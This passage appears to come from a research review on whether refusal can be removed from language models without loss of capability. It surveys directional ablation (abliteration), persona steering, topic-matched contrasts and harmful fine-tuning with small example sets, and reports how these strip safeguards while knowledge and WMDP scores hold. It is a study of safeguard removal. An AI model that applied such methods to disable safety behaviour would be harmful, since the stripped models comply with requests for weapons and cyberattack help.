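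An earlier study by the same researcher, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), compared publicly available ways of removing the refusal direction. Of its three ability tests, the arithmetic test GSM8K was the most sensitive, with results ranging from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81 points depending on the model and method. The largest loss took one model from about 71% to about 52%, a relative drop of 26.5%. For two of the methods, however, the average change across three models was less than 0.3 points.

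### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these tests measured models that answer directly or had their reasoning switched off. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) applied directional ablation to four of them. The models complied with more harmful requests, but ablation worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%, so a model that had scored 60% would fall to between 57% and 42%.

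Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in reasoning models as in ordinary chat models. Small errors that build up over a long answer could also produce the same loss. Suppose the edit adds a 1% chance, at each step, of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. Accuracy on one-step questions would barely change, but a 30-step solution would avoid such a mistake only 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30), a relative loss of 26%. The edit would then have done slight damage everywhere, and reasoning tests would detect it better because their answers take more steps.

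The refusal direction may also have been less exact. A reasoning model can decide to refuse at many points in its chain of thought, which makes it less clear where to measure the difference between refusing and complying. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the end of the prompt and the whole chain of thought. Removing a poorly chosen direction would reduce refusal less and damage more of the model's other abilities, which is roughly what they found.

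Bypassing refusal with prompts also reduces capability to some extent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models lose less on average, with the loss falling from 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% in Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

### What an unchanged score can hide

A small average loss can include a large loss on one test. A mean loss of 4.2 points over five tests could be 4.2 points on each, or 21 points on one and none on the rest. The score on a single test is also an average over its questions, so it stays the same if an edit turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones.

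Young (2026) measured how far the edited models had drifted from the originals on harmless requests, both in the first token (a word or part of a word) and over the whole reply. First-token drift had no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03), but models that drifted more over the whole reply tended to lose more ability (−0.48). A multiple-choice test that asks for one letter checks only the start of a reply, so it could miss this kind of damage.

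Nguyen and colleagues ran a control that shows how much MMLU can miss. Besides removing the refusal direction, they removed randomly chosen directions from the same models for comparison. They then measured MMLU scores and a seemingly unrelated ability, telling the model's own replies from ones someone else had started for it. To test this ability, they forced a model to begin its answer with words they had written, let it continue, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The recognition gap is how much more often the model said it meant its natural replies than its forced ones, in percentage points. The gap for random directions is an average over ten of them.

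| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: refusal direction removed | MMLU: random direction removed | Gap: original | Gap: refusal direction removed | Gap: random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
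| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

The table omits Qwen3-32B, which had almost no gap before the edit. In the other five models, removing the refusal direction closed most or all of the gap and changed MMLU by no more than a point. Removing a random direction changed MMLU just as little, but it also closed more than half of the gap in four of the five models. So an edit can change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely changing its MMLU score, even when the edit has nothing to do with refusal.

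The result for Gemma-3-12B supports the same point. Nguyen and colleagues could not find a clean refusal direction in this model. Ablating the one they used removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour along with refusal, yet the model's MMLU score rose by 0.1 points.

The MMLU results are still good evidence that ablated models keep the ability to pick out the right answers to general-knowledge questions, which is most of premise 1's claim about knowledge. They provide little evidence that nothing else has changed.

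### Changes where there is nothing to refuse

In one experiment, an ablated model did better than the original at detecting concepts injected into its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream and ask whether it detects an injected thought. When a concept had been injected, Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of trials before refusal ablation and 63.8% after. In trials with no injection, false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and four other models showed similar effects.

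The researchers hypothesize that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that removing refusal weakens this denial. In support, they found that training models to affirm such states also raised detection. If they are right, the original model already had the ability but rarely showed it. This complicates the claim that ablation spares capability, because a capability test measures what a model does, and a model's disposition can lower its score.

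The original model did best with fairly strong injections, but the ablated model became less coherent at that strength, so the researchers compared the two using weaker injections.

A greater tendency to answer yes doesn't explain these two self-report results very well. It would lead ablated models to report more injected thoughts and to claim words that were forced on them, but false reports of injected thoughts rose much less than true ones. In the other experiment, ablation raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B claimed forced replies as its own from 28.6% to 60.6%, but raised the rate for its natural replies by only about four points.

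The most direct test of whether ablation changes unrelated behaviour uses a task that no model refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave models the role of research director at an investment fund. Each week the model read reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. Short-term price movements are close to random, so a difference between two models' predictions reflects their inclinations more than their skill.

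Fafuła compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model. Each of the four versions made five predictions per company per week for 60 companies over 18 weeks, or 21,600 predictions in total. The originals never refused, and both versions of each model saw the same material. The abliterated Gemma still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered the prediction that the abliterated versions would be more optimistic.

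The market's rise over the period cannot explain a difference between two models given the same reports, and both gaps persisted in weeks when the market fell. The edited models had not become obviously less competent. Every answer was in the required format, and the two Qwen versions scored the same on the study's other checks of instruction-following. The abliterated Gemma was somewhat worse at naming a concrete event that would change its answer.

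After ablation, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fafuła treats this as the most surprising result and uses it to argue against the idea that ablation simply frees models to say what they think, which should have raised confidence in both. The argument relies heavily on Gemma's change, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but less than a hundredth of the scale. It may be safer to say that confidence rose in Qwen and hardly changed in Gemma.

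There are other reasons for caution. One registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed because almost no answers fell in that range. Fafuła finalized the list of words used to measure doubt only after the run, so the finding that abliterated models used fewer of them is exploratory. Both edited models came from the same outside developer, whose exact procedure is not fully public. The study used only one task, in Polish, and Fafuła notes that the optimism might be part of a broader shift towards agreeable or positive answers.

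Fafuła also found an error in the setup. The edited Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions. This kind of error could affect other work on downloaded models. Fafuła discarded those results and reran the model with the correct file, because otherwise the comparison would have mixed the effect of the formatting with that of the edit.

### Clean removal, damage or shared representation

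Ablating the refusal direction might remove only refusal. It might instead do slight damage throughout the model that knowledge tests don't detect. Or the model might also use that direction for other things, so that removing it affects them all.

Llama-3 70B's nearly unchanged scores on knowledge, science and arithmetic are consistent with ablation removing refusal and little else. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar result for a small model, OLMo-3-7B. Ablation cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its accuracy in judging moral scenarios fell only from 75% to 73%. Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations vary very little along the refusal direction, which would explain why removing it has little effect on other abilities. But this is one model, and it refused only a quarter of the requests before ablation. A direction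 with little variation can also still carry something important, since refusal itself depends on one.

Removing the refusal direction does not always affect only refusal. In tasks where the model was not deciding whether to answer a harmful request, removal eliminated the recognition gap, sharply increased detection of injected thoughts, and made stock predictions more optimistic.

General damage and shared representation are harder to tell apart, but their effects should differ. If removing the refusal direction damages the model generally, performance should fall most on tasks that leave little room for error, and removing a random direction should have similar effects. If the model also uses the refusal direction for something other than refusal, removing it should cause specific changes that recur across models and that removing random directions does not cause.

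Removing the refusal direction seems both to damage the model generally and to disrupt other behaviours that share the direction. The losses in arithmetic and long reasoning look like damage, particularly since they vary so much with the model and the method. In Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction closed the recognition gap just as well as removing the refusal direction, which also suggests general fragility. In Gemma-3-27B, removing random directions left the gap intact while removing the refusal direction closed it, so refusal and recognition probably shared the direction in that model. The drop in TruthfulQA scores also looks more like sharing, because it appeared in five model families.

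The optimism result could come from losing the refusal direction or from being edited at all. It appeared in both model families, as expected if the refusal direction also affects optimism, but Fafuła compared only original and abliterated models. Testing a version with a random direction removed would show which explanation is right.

Sharing would count against the claim that refusal has its own mechanism, but refusal and general knowledge could still be modified separately. The evidence that they can be is fairly good for ordinary chat models and weaker for reasoning models. It doesn't cover the knowledge that unlearning targets, because none of these studies reports how ablated models score on WMDP. A steady MMLU score is only indirect evidence that their WMDP scores would also hold steady.

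## Is the refusal direction the model's safety disposition or only the step that produces a refusal?

A model that stops refusing after ablation may no longer detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. It may even have lost little more than its tendency to open with "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues measured what the models wrote, so their results are consistent with all three possibilities.

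The difference matters for premise 1. Recognising harm is a capability, so if ablation removes it, ablation has not spared capability.

### Where harm and refusal show up

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models recognize harm separately from refusing, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Chat templates add a few tokens after the user's request to mark where the model's reply begins. Without those tokens, the models refused fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form after the request has ended.

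Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template. To learn what each position encodes, they needed harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Chat models make both kinds of mistake. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for refused harmful requests (μ₁) and for accepted harmless ones (μ₂). They then scored the mistaken cases with

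s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where h is the activation for the request. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A positive s means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones.

At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless ones mostly had negative scores, so the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

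Zhao and colleagues could therefore compute two directions. The harmfulness direction uses activations at the end of the request and is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction uses activations at the end of the template and is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1.

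Adding either direction to harmless requests can cause refusals. In Llama 3 the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. In the other two models the harmfulness direction was much less effective, perhaps because a signal of harm is not always enough to trigger a refusal.

### Changing the judgement or changing the reply

A model will refuse a request if it represents the request as harmful or if it is pushed towards refusing. To separate these causes, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about its potential for harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A stronger representation of harm should therefore produce "Certainly", while a push towards refusal should produce "No".

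| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The results were similar with other wordings and in the other models. If the refusal direction mainly represented harm, adding it to a harmless request should have produced "Certainly", as adding the harmfulness direction did. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", although the requests were no more harmful, so subtracting it seems to push the model towards saying yes.

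The test is weaker evidence that the refusal direction has no effect on judgement. Adding the direction pushes the model towards "No", which is the right answer for a harmless request, and subtracting it pushes the model towards "Certainly", which is the right answer for a harmful one. Either push could mask a small change in judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter comparison with random directions of the same size, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies in Llama. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for Llama-3.1. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and they did not test larger models.

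### Does recognition of harm survive ablation?

The small cosine suggests that a model could still judge harm after its refusal direction is ablated. If the harmfulness and refusal directions both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1, ablating the refusal direction leaves √(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995 of the harmfulness direction's length, so almost all of the signal remains for later layers to use. However, Zhao and colleagues only added and subtracted directions, and did not ask ablated models to judge harm.

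Zhao and colleagues checked whether the signal of harm was present when unaltered models complied with harmful requests. They averaged s, their measure of this signal, over all layers at the end of the request and treated a positive value as a warning. Among the harmful requests that each model accepted, this gave a warning for 93.9% in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. So the two newer models often complied with harmful requests that they had not detected as harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, also affected the signal of harm. Persuasive rewording could lower it, whereas other kinds of jailbreak mostly lowered the refusal signal. The signal of harm also survived some harmful fine-tuning.

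Reblitz-Richardson had ablated models judge 48 moral scenarios. OLMo-3-7B judged about as well as before ablation. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, which is within the range produced by ablating random directions. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 75% to 60.4%, whereas ablating random directions left it at about 74.7%. Ablation at half strength lowered Llama's score by 8.3 points while its refusal rate was still 90%, so in this model the edit damaged moral judgement before it greatly reduced refusal.

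Even in Llama, a simple classifier could still identify moral content from the activations with perfect accuracy, so the model had kept the information but used it less well.

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal draws on different information in different models. He paired similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied part of the model's activations from one to the other. In OLMo-3, copying more of the directions that carry moral content reproduced more of the change in moral judgement, up to 66%. The share of the change in refusal that it reproduced levelled off at about 24%, close to what copying the harmfulness direction alone achieved. In Llama-3.1, the same kind of copying reproduced 85% of the change in refusal and 79% of the change in moral judgement.

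On this account, refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow signal of harm, so removing that signal leaves the rest of moral judgement intact. In Llama, refusal and judgement overlap much more. However, the OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs, and the gap between the two behaviours is statistically uncertain.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. A user may ask a text-only model to draw a portrait, leave out a detail that it needs, or ask "Why did you hit me?" as though the model had a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request. Some involved safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The others included incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

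In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sampling error cannot explain this spread, because directions calculated from different samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.95 or more. The safety directions were mostly close to one another and further from those for missing information or missing abilities.

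Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and it normally refused half of each group. When they strongly added any one of the directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had a much weaker effect in Llama-3-8B and no useful effect in Qwen-7B.

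These figures come from a push strong enough to make Gemma refuse nearly everything, which leaves little room for differences between directions. With a weaker push, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 96–100% of harmless requests, while the directions for missing information or abilities made it refuse 47–71%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge this difference but point out that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together along every direction.

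The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. The researchers steered a model along the direction for requests that treat it as human and asked it how to steal money from an old lady. It replied that, as an AI, it was incapable of stealing. In Gemma, every refusal produced with this direction cited the model's nature or abilities, while 88% of those produced with the crime direction cited safety or ethics.

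Ablation gave a less uniform result. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model still refused after Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety refusals:

| Kind of request | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No definite answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |
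| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Help with crime | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| General safety concerns | 15 | 43 | 17 |

Many of the refusals unrelated to safety therefore survived, often at rates of 30–50%. The Gemma column is the most reliable because the researchers chose requests that Gemma had refused before the edit. The other two models received the same requests but may have refused fewer of them to begin with, which would lower their figures. Llama still refused 43% of the requests in the general safety concerns category, so removing one direction does not always remove even the safety refusals.

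In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found a sharper separation in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, but the model still declined to answer questions when it lacked the knowledge. The rate of those refusals rose from 82% to 88%, which could be chance. Removing the direction for missing knowledge had only a weak effect, so this is a single dissociation.

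The surviving refusals are relevant to premise 4. A model with its safety direction removed can keep much of its tendency to admit ignorance and to decline to fake an ability. These are arguably safe behaviours too, since a model that invents medical facts can hurt someone.

Overlap between refusal directions helps explain why adding different ones has such similar effects while removing them does not. Suppose two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding one also moves the activations half as far along the other, so a large enough addition will trigger either kind of refusal. Ablating one leaves √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 of the other's length. The near-identical effects of adding the directions are therefore weak evidence that all refusals share a mechanism.

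Joad and colleagues have other evidence that different kinds of refusal share a part. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 1,000 features that best marked each kind of refusal, nearly 90% were the same for all 11 kinds. Most of the comparisons used the same pool of harmless requests, which may have increased the overlap.

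### Several directions, and what right angles leave open

Even refusals of harmful requests may not depend on one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Their criteria were much the same as Arditi and colleagues', but they found whole cones of directions that met them. A cone contains every combination

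r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. Every direction within the cone controls refusal.

Their optimised directions also lowered TruthfulQA scores less than the averaged directions did. Ablation had reduced scores on this test in all five of Arditi and colleagues' largest models. Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.8 before ablation, 63.3 without the averaged direction and 67.9 without the optimised one. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced the loss by about 40%. Some of the loss therefore comes from how researchers find the direction, and removing refusal does not require it. But the search rewarded directions that left harmless replies unchanged, so the smaller loss is partly a result of what the researchers trained for.

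Wollschläger and colleagues also show that two directions at right angles can still affect each other. For example, suppose an activation has components (3, 1) along two such directions, and the next layer adds twice the first number to the second, giving (3, 7). If an ablation sets the first number to 0 before that layer, the output is (0, 1). The second number is now 1 instead of 7, although the ablation changed only the first. Real networks also have non-linear steps, which create more ways for this to happen.

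The paper therefore uses a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected through the later layers. Several refusal directions meet it. If removing any one of them can stop a refusal, they are unlikely to be backups for one another, because a backup would preserve the refusal. They look more like separate conditions that must all hold before the model refuses.

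The same warning applies to Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.1. Ablating the refusal direction leaves the harmfulness direction with 99.5% of its length, but the harmfulness direction can still change in later layers. The moral scenarios are better evidence because they test the behavior of the whole edited network.

### Whether the direction also carries the topic

The harmful requests used to compute a refusal direction are usually about subjects such as weapons or fraud, while the harmless ones can be about anything. The two sets differ in topic as well as in harm, so the direction may reflect both differences. Comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as breaking into a network and defending one, should remove the difference in topic.

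Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, compared refusal directions found in Qwen 3.5 2B with and without matching the harmful and harmless requests by topic. Removing directions from the usual, unmatched comparison could eliminate all refusals in a test of ten harmful requests. When the directions came from the matched comparison, the model always refused at least nine of the ten.

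Petrov concludes that the topic part makes the usual direction large enough to work. Matching the topics made the difference between the averages about ten times smaller, and Petrov argues that removing so small a component has no visible effect. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because standard ablation scales the direction to length 1, however short the original difference was. Random variation between prompts can, however, distort a short difference more easily.

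The result suggests that topic is mixed into the usual refusal direction, but it comes from one small model, ten test requests and matched prompts that Petrov wrote by hand. Most of the model's layers also use a different form of attention from that used in the models in earlier ablation work. Petrov does not claim that the finding extends to other models.

Joad and colleagues' results suggest that topic plays a smaller role. Each of their 11 kinds of request covered many subjects. They also rewrote safety requests to keep the same topic but ask for something beyond the model's abilities. When they steered the model along the direction calculated from the rewritten requests, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's nature or abilities, compared with 6 before steering. Three other rewrites produced small shifts and two produced none, so the direction seems to depend at least partly on the reason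 for refusing.

If the refusal direction also encodes information about topic, that would matter for the comparison with unlearning. Removing the direction could blur the model's representation of weapons or hacking, which are subjects WMDP tests, while hardly changing its MMLU score. Petrov found that the edit barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, but such a check would probably miss a loss confined to dangerous subjects.

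### The character the model plays

Refusal may depend on the model's persona as well as on the request. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, calculated a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting activations under instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. Adding this direction cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

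The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona does not simply cancel refusal, although a strong push along the persona direction would still subtract some of the refusal direction. When they added the refusal direction back in Llama, refusals stayed at 2.6% if they added it early in the network but rose to as much as 65.5% if they added it late. They infer that the model still computes a decision to refuse, and that the persona blocks this decision before it reaches the output.

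Removing the persona direction at the layer where it had been added brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. This result is less informative than the size of the recovery suggests, because removing the direction there simply undid the change. Removing it at a slightly later layer restored refusals to 85.9%, which better supports the idea that later layers respond to the persona.

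Many of the steered models' replies were incoherent or only partly responsive. In Llama, 56.2% were degenerate in this way, and 42.2% bypassed refusal. Zhong and Li did not compare this with adding a random direction of the same size, so general disruption may account for some of the lost refusals. If the persona effect holds up, the refusal direction is one of several steps that produce a refusal, and the tendency to refuse lies partly in how the model represents its own character.

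### A disposition, a decision or an output habit

One 2026 paper claims a "causal double dissociation" between recognising harm and refusing. Even if that is right, recognising harm is only one capability, and separating it from refusal would not show that a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, is separate from its tendency to act safely.

If the refusal direction is the model's safety disposition, ablating it should make the model less inclined to avoid harm in general. The model should then behave worse even when nobody makes a harmful request, and perhaps judge right and wrong differently. Llama-3.1's weaker moral judgement after ablation is the best support for this reading. But that was also a loss of ability, so the model that ablation affected the most beyond refusal is a poor example of ablation preserving capability. OLMo and Qwen2.5 showed no clear loss of this kind.

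If the direction only produces an output habit, an ablated model has lost only a tendency to begin with "No" or "I'm sorry". The test with "Certainly" and "No" fits this explanation well. Losing the habit could still have large effects, because each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with agreement is likely to continue that way. But it cannot be a general habit of declining, since ablated models still often decline when a question is incomplete or they don't know the answer.

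Most of the evidence suggests that ablation removes the decision to refuse, while the model still registers the harm. This explains why OLMo and Qwen2.5 kept their moral judgement and why refusals on other grounds often survived. This interpretation is less certain for Llama-3.1, where refusal and moral judgement seem to share more of the network.

On this reading, premise 1 is true only of the step from recognising harm to declining a request, which is narrower than safety. Ablation impairs that step and can leave the recognition intact. None of these experiments tested whether the model would still avoid harm that no request asks for, such as deceiving a user in the middle of a task.

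## Does fine-tuning on harmful data remove safety without touching ability?

Ablation seems to remove a step between recognising harm and declining a request. Harmful fine-tuning, the other intervention in premise 1, also stops the model from refusing, but it does so through further training, which could change much more of the model.

### A little more training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little training this takes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on several sets of examples, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5 before and after training:

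| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Alpaca and Dolly are datasets with no harmful purpose. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on them makes a model forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness counteracts the safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reported that training on arithmetic word problems also substantially reduced refusal.

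The results with harmless data make it more likely that refusal is easier to disrupt than knowledge. If harmful fine-tuning removes refusal without changing test scores, part of the reason may be that almost any further training disrupts refusal before anything else.

### What fine-tuning is free to change

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the answers in the training examples more probable. It reduces the loss

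L = −Σ log p(answer | request)

where the sum runs over the examples. If the model gives a harmful answer a probability of 1%, that answer adds 4.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 50% cuts this to 0.7.

Fine-tuning can make the harmful answers more probable in several ways. The model could lose its refusals, stop representing the request as harmful, learn a habit of agreeing, or take on the character of someone who gives such answers. Any of these changes would lower the loss, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can combine them. Ablation is more constrained because it only subtracts a direction.

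Fine-tuning is better evidence than unlearning in another respect. Unlike RMU's loss, the loss above has no term that protects the model's other abilities, so if they survive, it is not because the model was trained to keep them.

### Fine-tuning and ablation on the same models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared refusal ablation with harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. For each model, they removed the refusal direction from one copy, trained another on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and trained others on harmless data. Ablation failed on the smallest model, and they could not produce a good ablated version of the largest.

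They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, counting the most probable letter as the answer. They measured compliance with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Finally, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | Compliance (biology) | Answer quality |
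|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 73 | 0 | 93 |
| | Ablated | 74 | 98 | 92 |
| | Harmful fine-tuning | 73 | 73 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Original | 82 | 18 | 97 |
| | Ablated | 82 | 99 | 98 |
| | Harmful fine-tuning | 82 | 78 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Original | 84 | 21 | 97 |
| | Ablated | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| | Harmful fine-tuning | 84 | 92 | 89 |

Ablation changed WMDP scores by no more than two points in any of the three subjects. The other ablation studies lacked such direct evidence that models keep the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. Harmful fine-tuning did no more damage than ablation, except in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lost six points in biology and five in chemistry.

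Harmful fine-tuning lowered answer quality by 5 to 23 points, a loss that a multiple-choice test would have missed. Ablation lowered it by 5 points in one small model and by no more than 2 in the rest. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be noise, but the 23-point drop is too large to be.

The training itself probably causes the drop in quality. Losing refusal does not explain it, because ablation removed more refusals than harmful fine-tuning in every model that went through both, yet lowered quality only slightly. Training on harmless data also lowered the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, to 81 or 83 depending on the amount of data. A model trained on a small set of similar answers may copy their style, and a judge may then mark down an answer even if it is factually correct.

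Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on biology from 0% to 86%, even though many of the examples were refusals of harmful requests. The same training cut Qwen2.5-72B's WMDP score in cybersecurity from 63 to 54, a larger loss than harmful fine-tuning caused in any model. The damage to hazardous knowledge therefore doesn't increase with the harmfulness of the training data.

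### Why the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its WMDP accuracy by its compliance rate. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. For biology, the product was 0.33 (0.57 × 0.58) for the fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights and 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80) for the one with 405 billion. The original models at both sizes scored 0.03 or less.

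A large model with its safeguards removed is more dangerous than a small one, partly because it knows more and partly because, in this family, it complied more often after training. The gap did not grow with every increase in model size. Llama-3.3-70B already complied with 18% of the biology requests before any intervention, so its gap was about 0.49, slightly smaller than the 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B.

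Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a rough measure. It combines compliance on one set of requests with accuracy on a different set of questions, and a model might know the answers to the questions without being able to give useful replies to the requests. A model that guessed every answer and refused nothing would also score 0.25. The two factors are more informative than their product about whether safety and capability are separate. In models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, removing the safeguards greatly changed compliance but hardly changed accuracy.

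### Whether the fine-tuned model still registers harm

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests still represent those requests as harmful. They fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance. The models then accepted harmful requests that they had not seen in training, but the signal of harm at the end of the request was almost unchanged, even with more training examples.

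A fine-tuned model also appears to keep a working refusal direction, unlike an ablated model. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful requests that it now accepted. Adding this direction to the activations for other harmless requests still made the model refuse them, though slightly less often as the number of training examples grew. Harmful requests apparently no longer push the activations far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal.

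Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, give a reason to be cautious about what the surviving signal shows. They trained a linear classifier on an original chat model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned version. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it still scored between 0.75 and 0.995 across the six models they tested.

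However, three base models without safety training scored between 0.907 and 0.944 when each had its own classifier, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built on them. A classifier based only on which words a prompt contained scored about 0.84. Most of what survives fine-tuning was therefore present before safety training, so it should be counted as a capability and not as a remaining part of the safety disposition.

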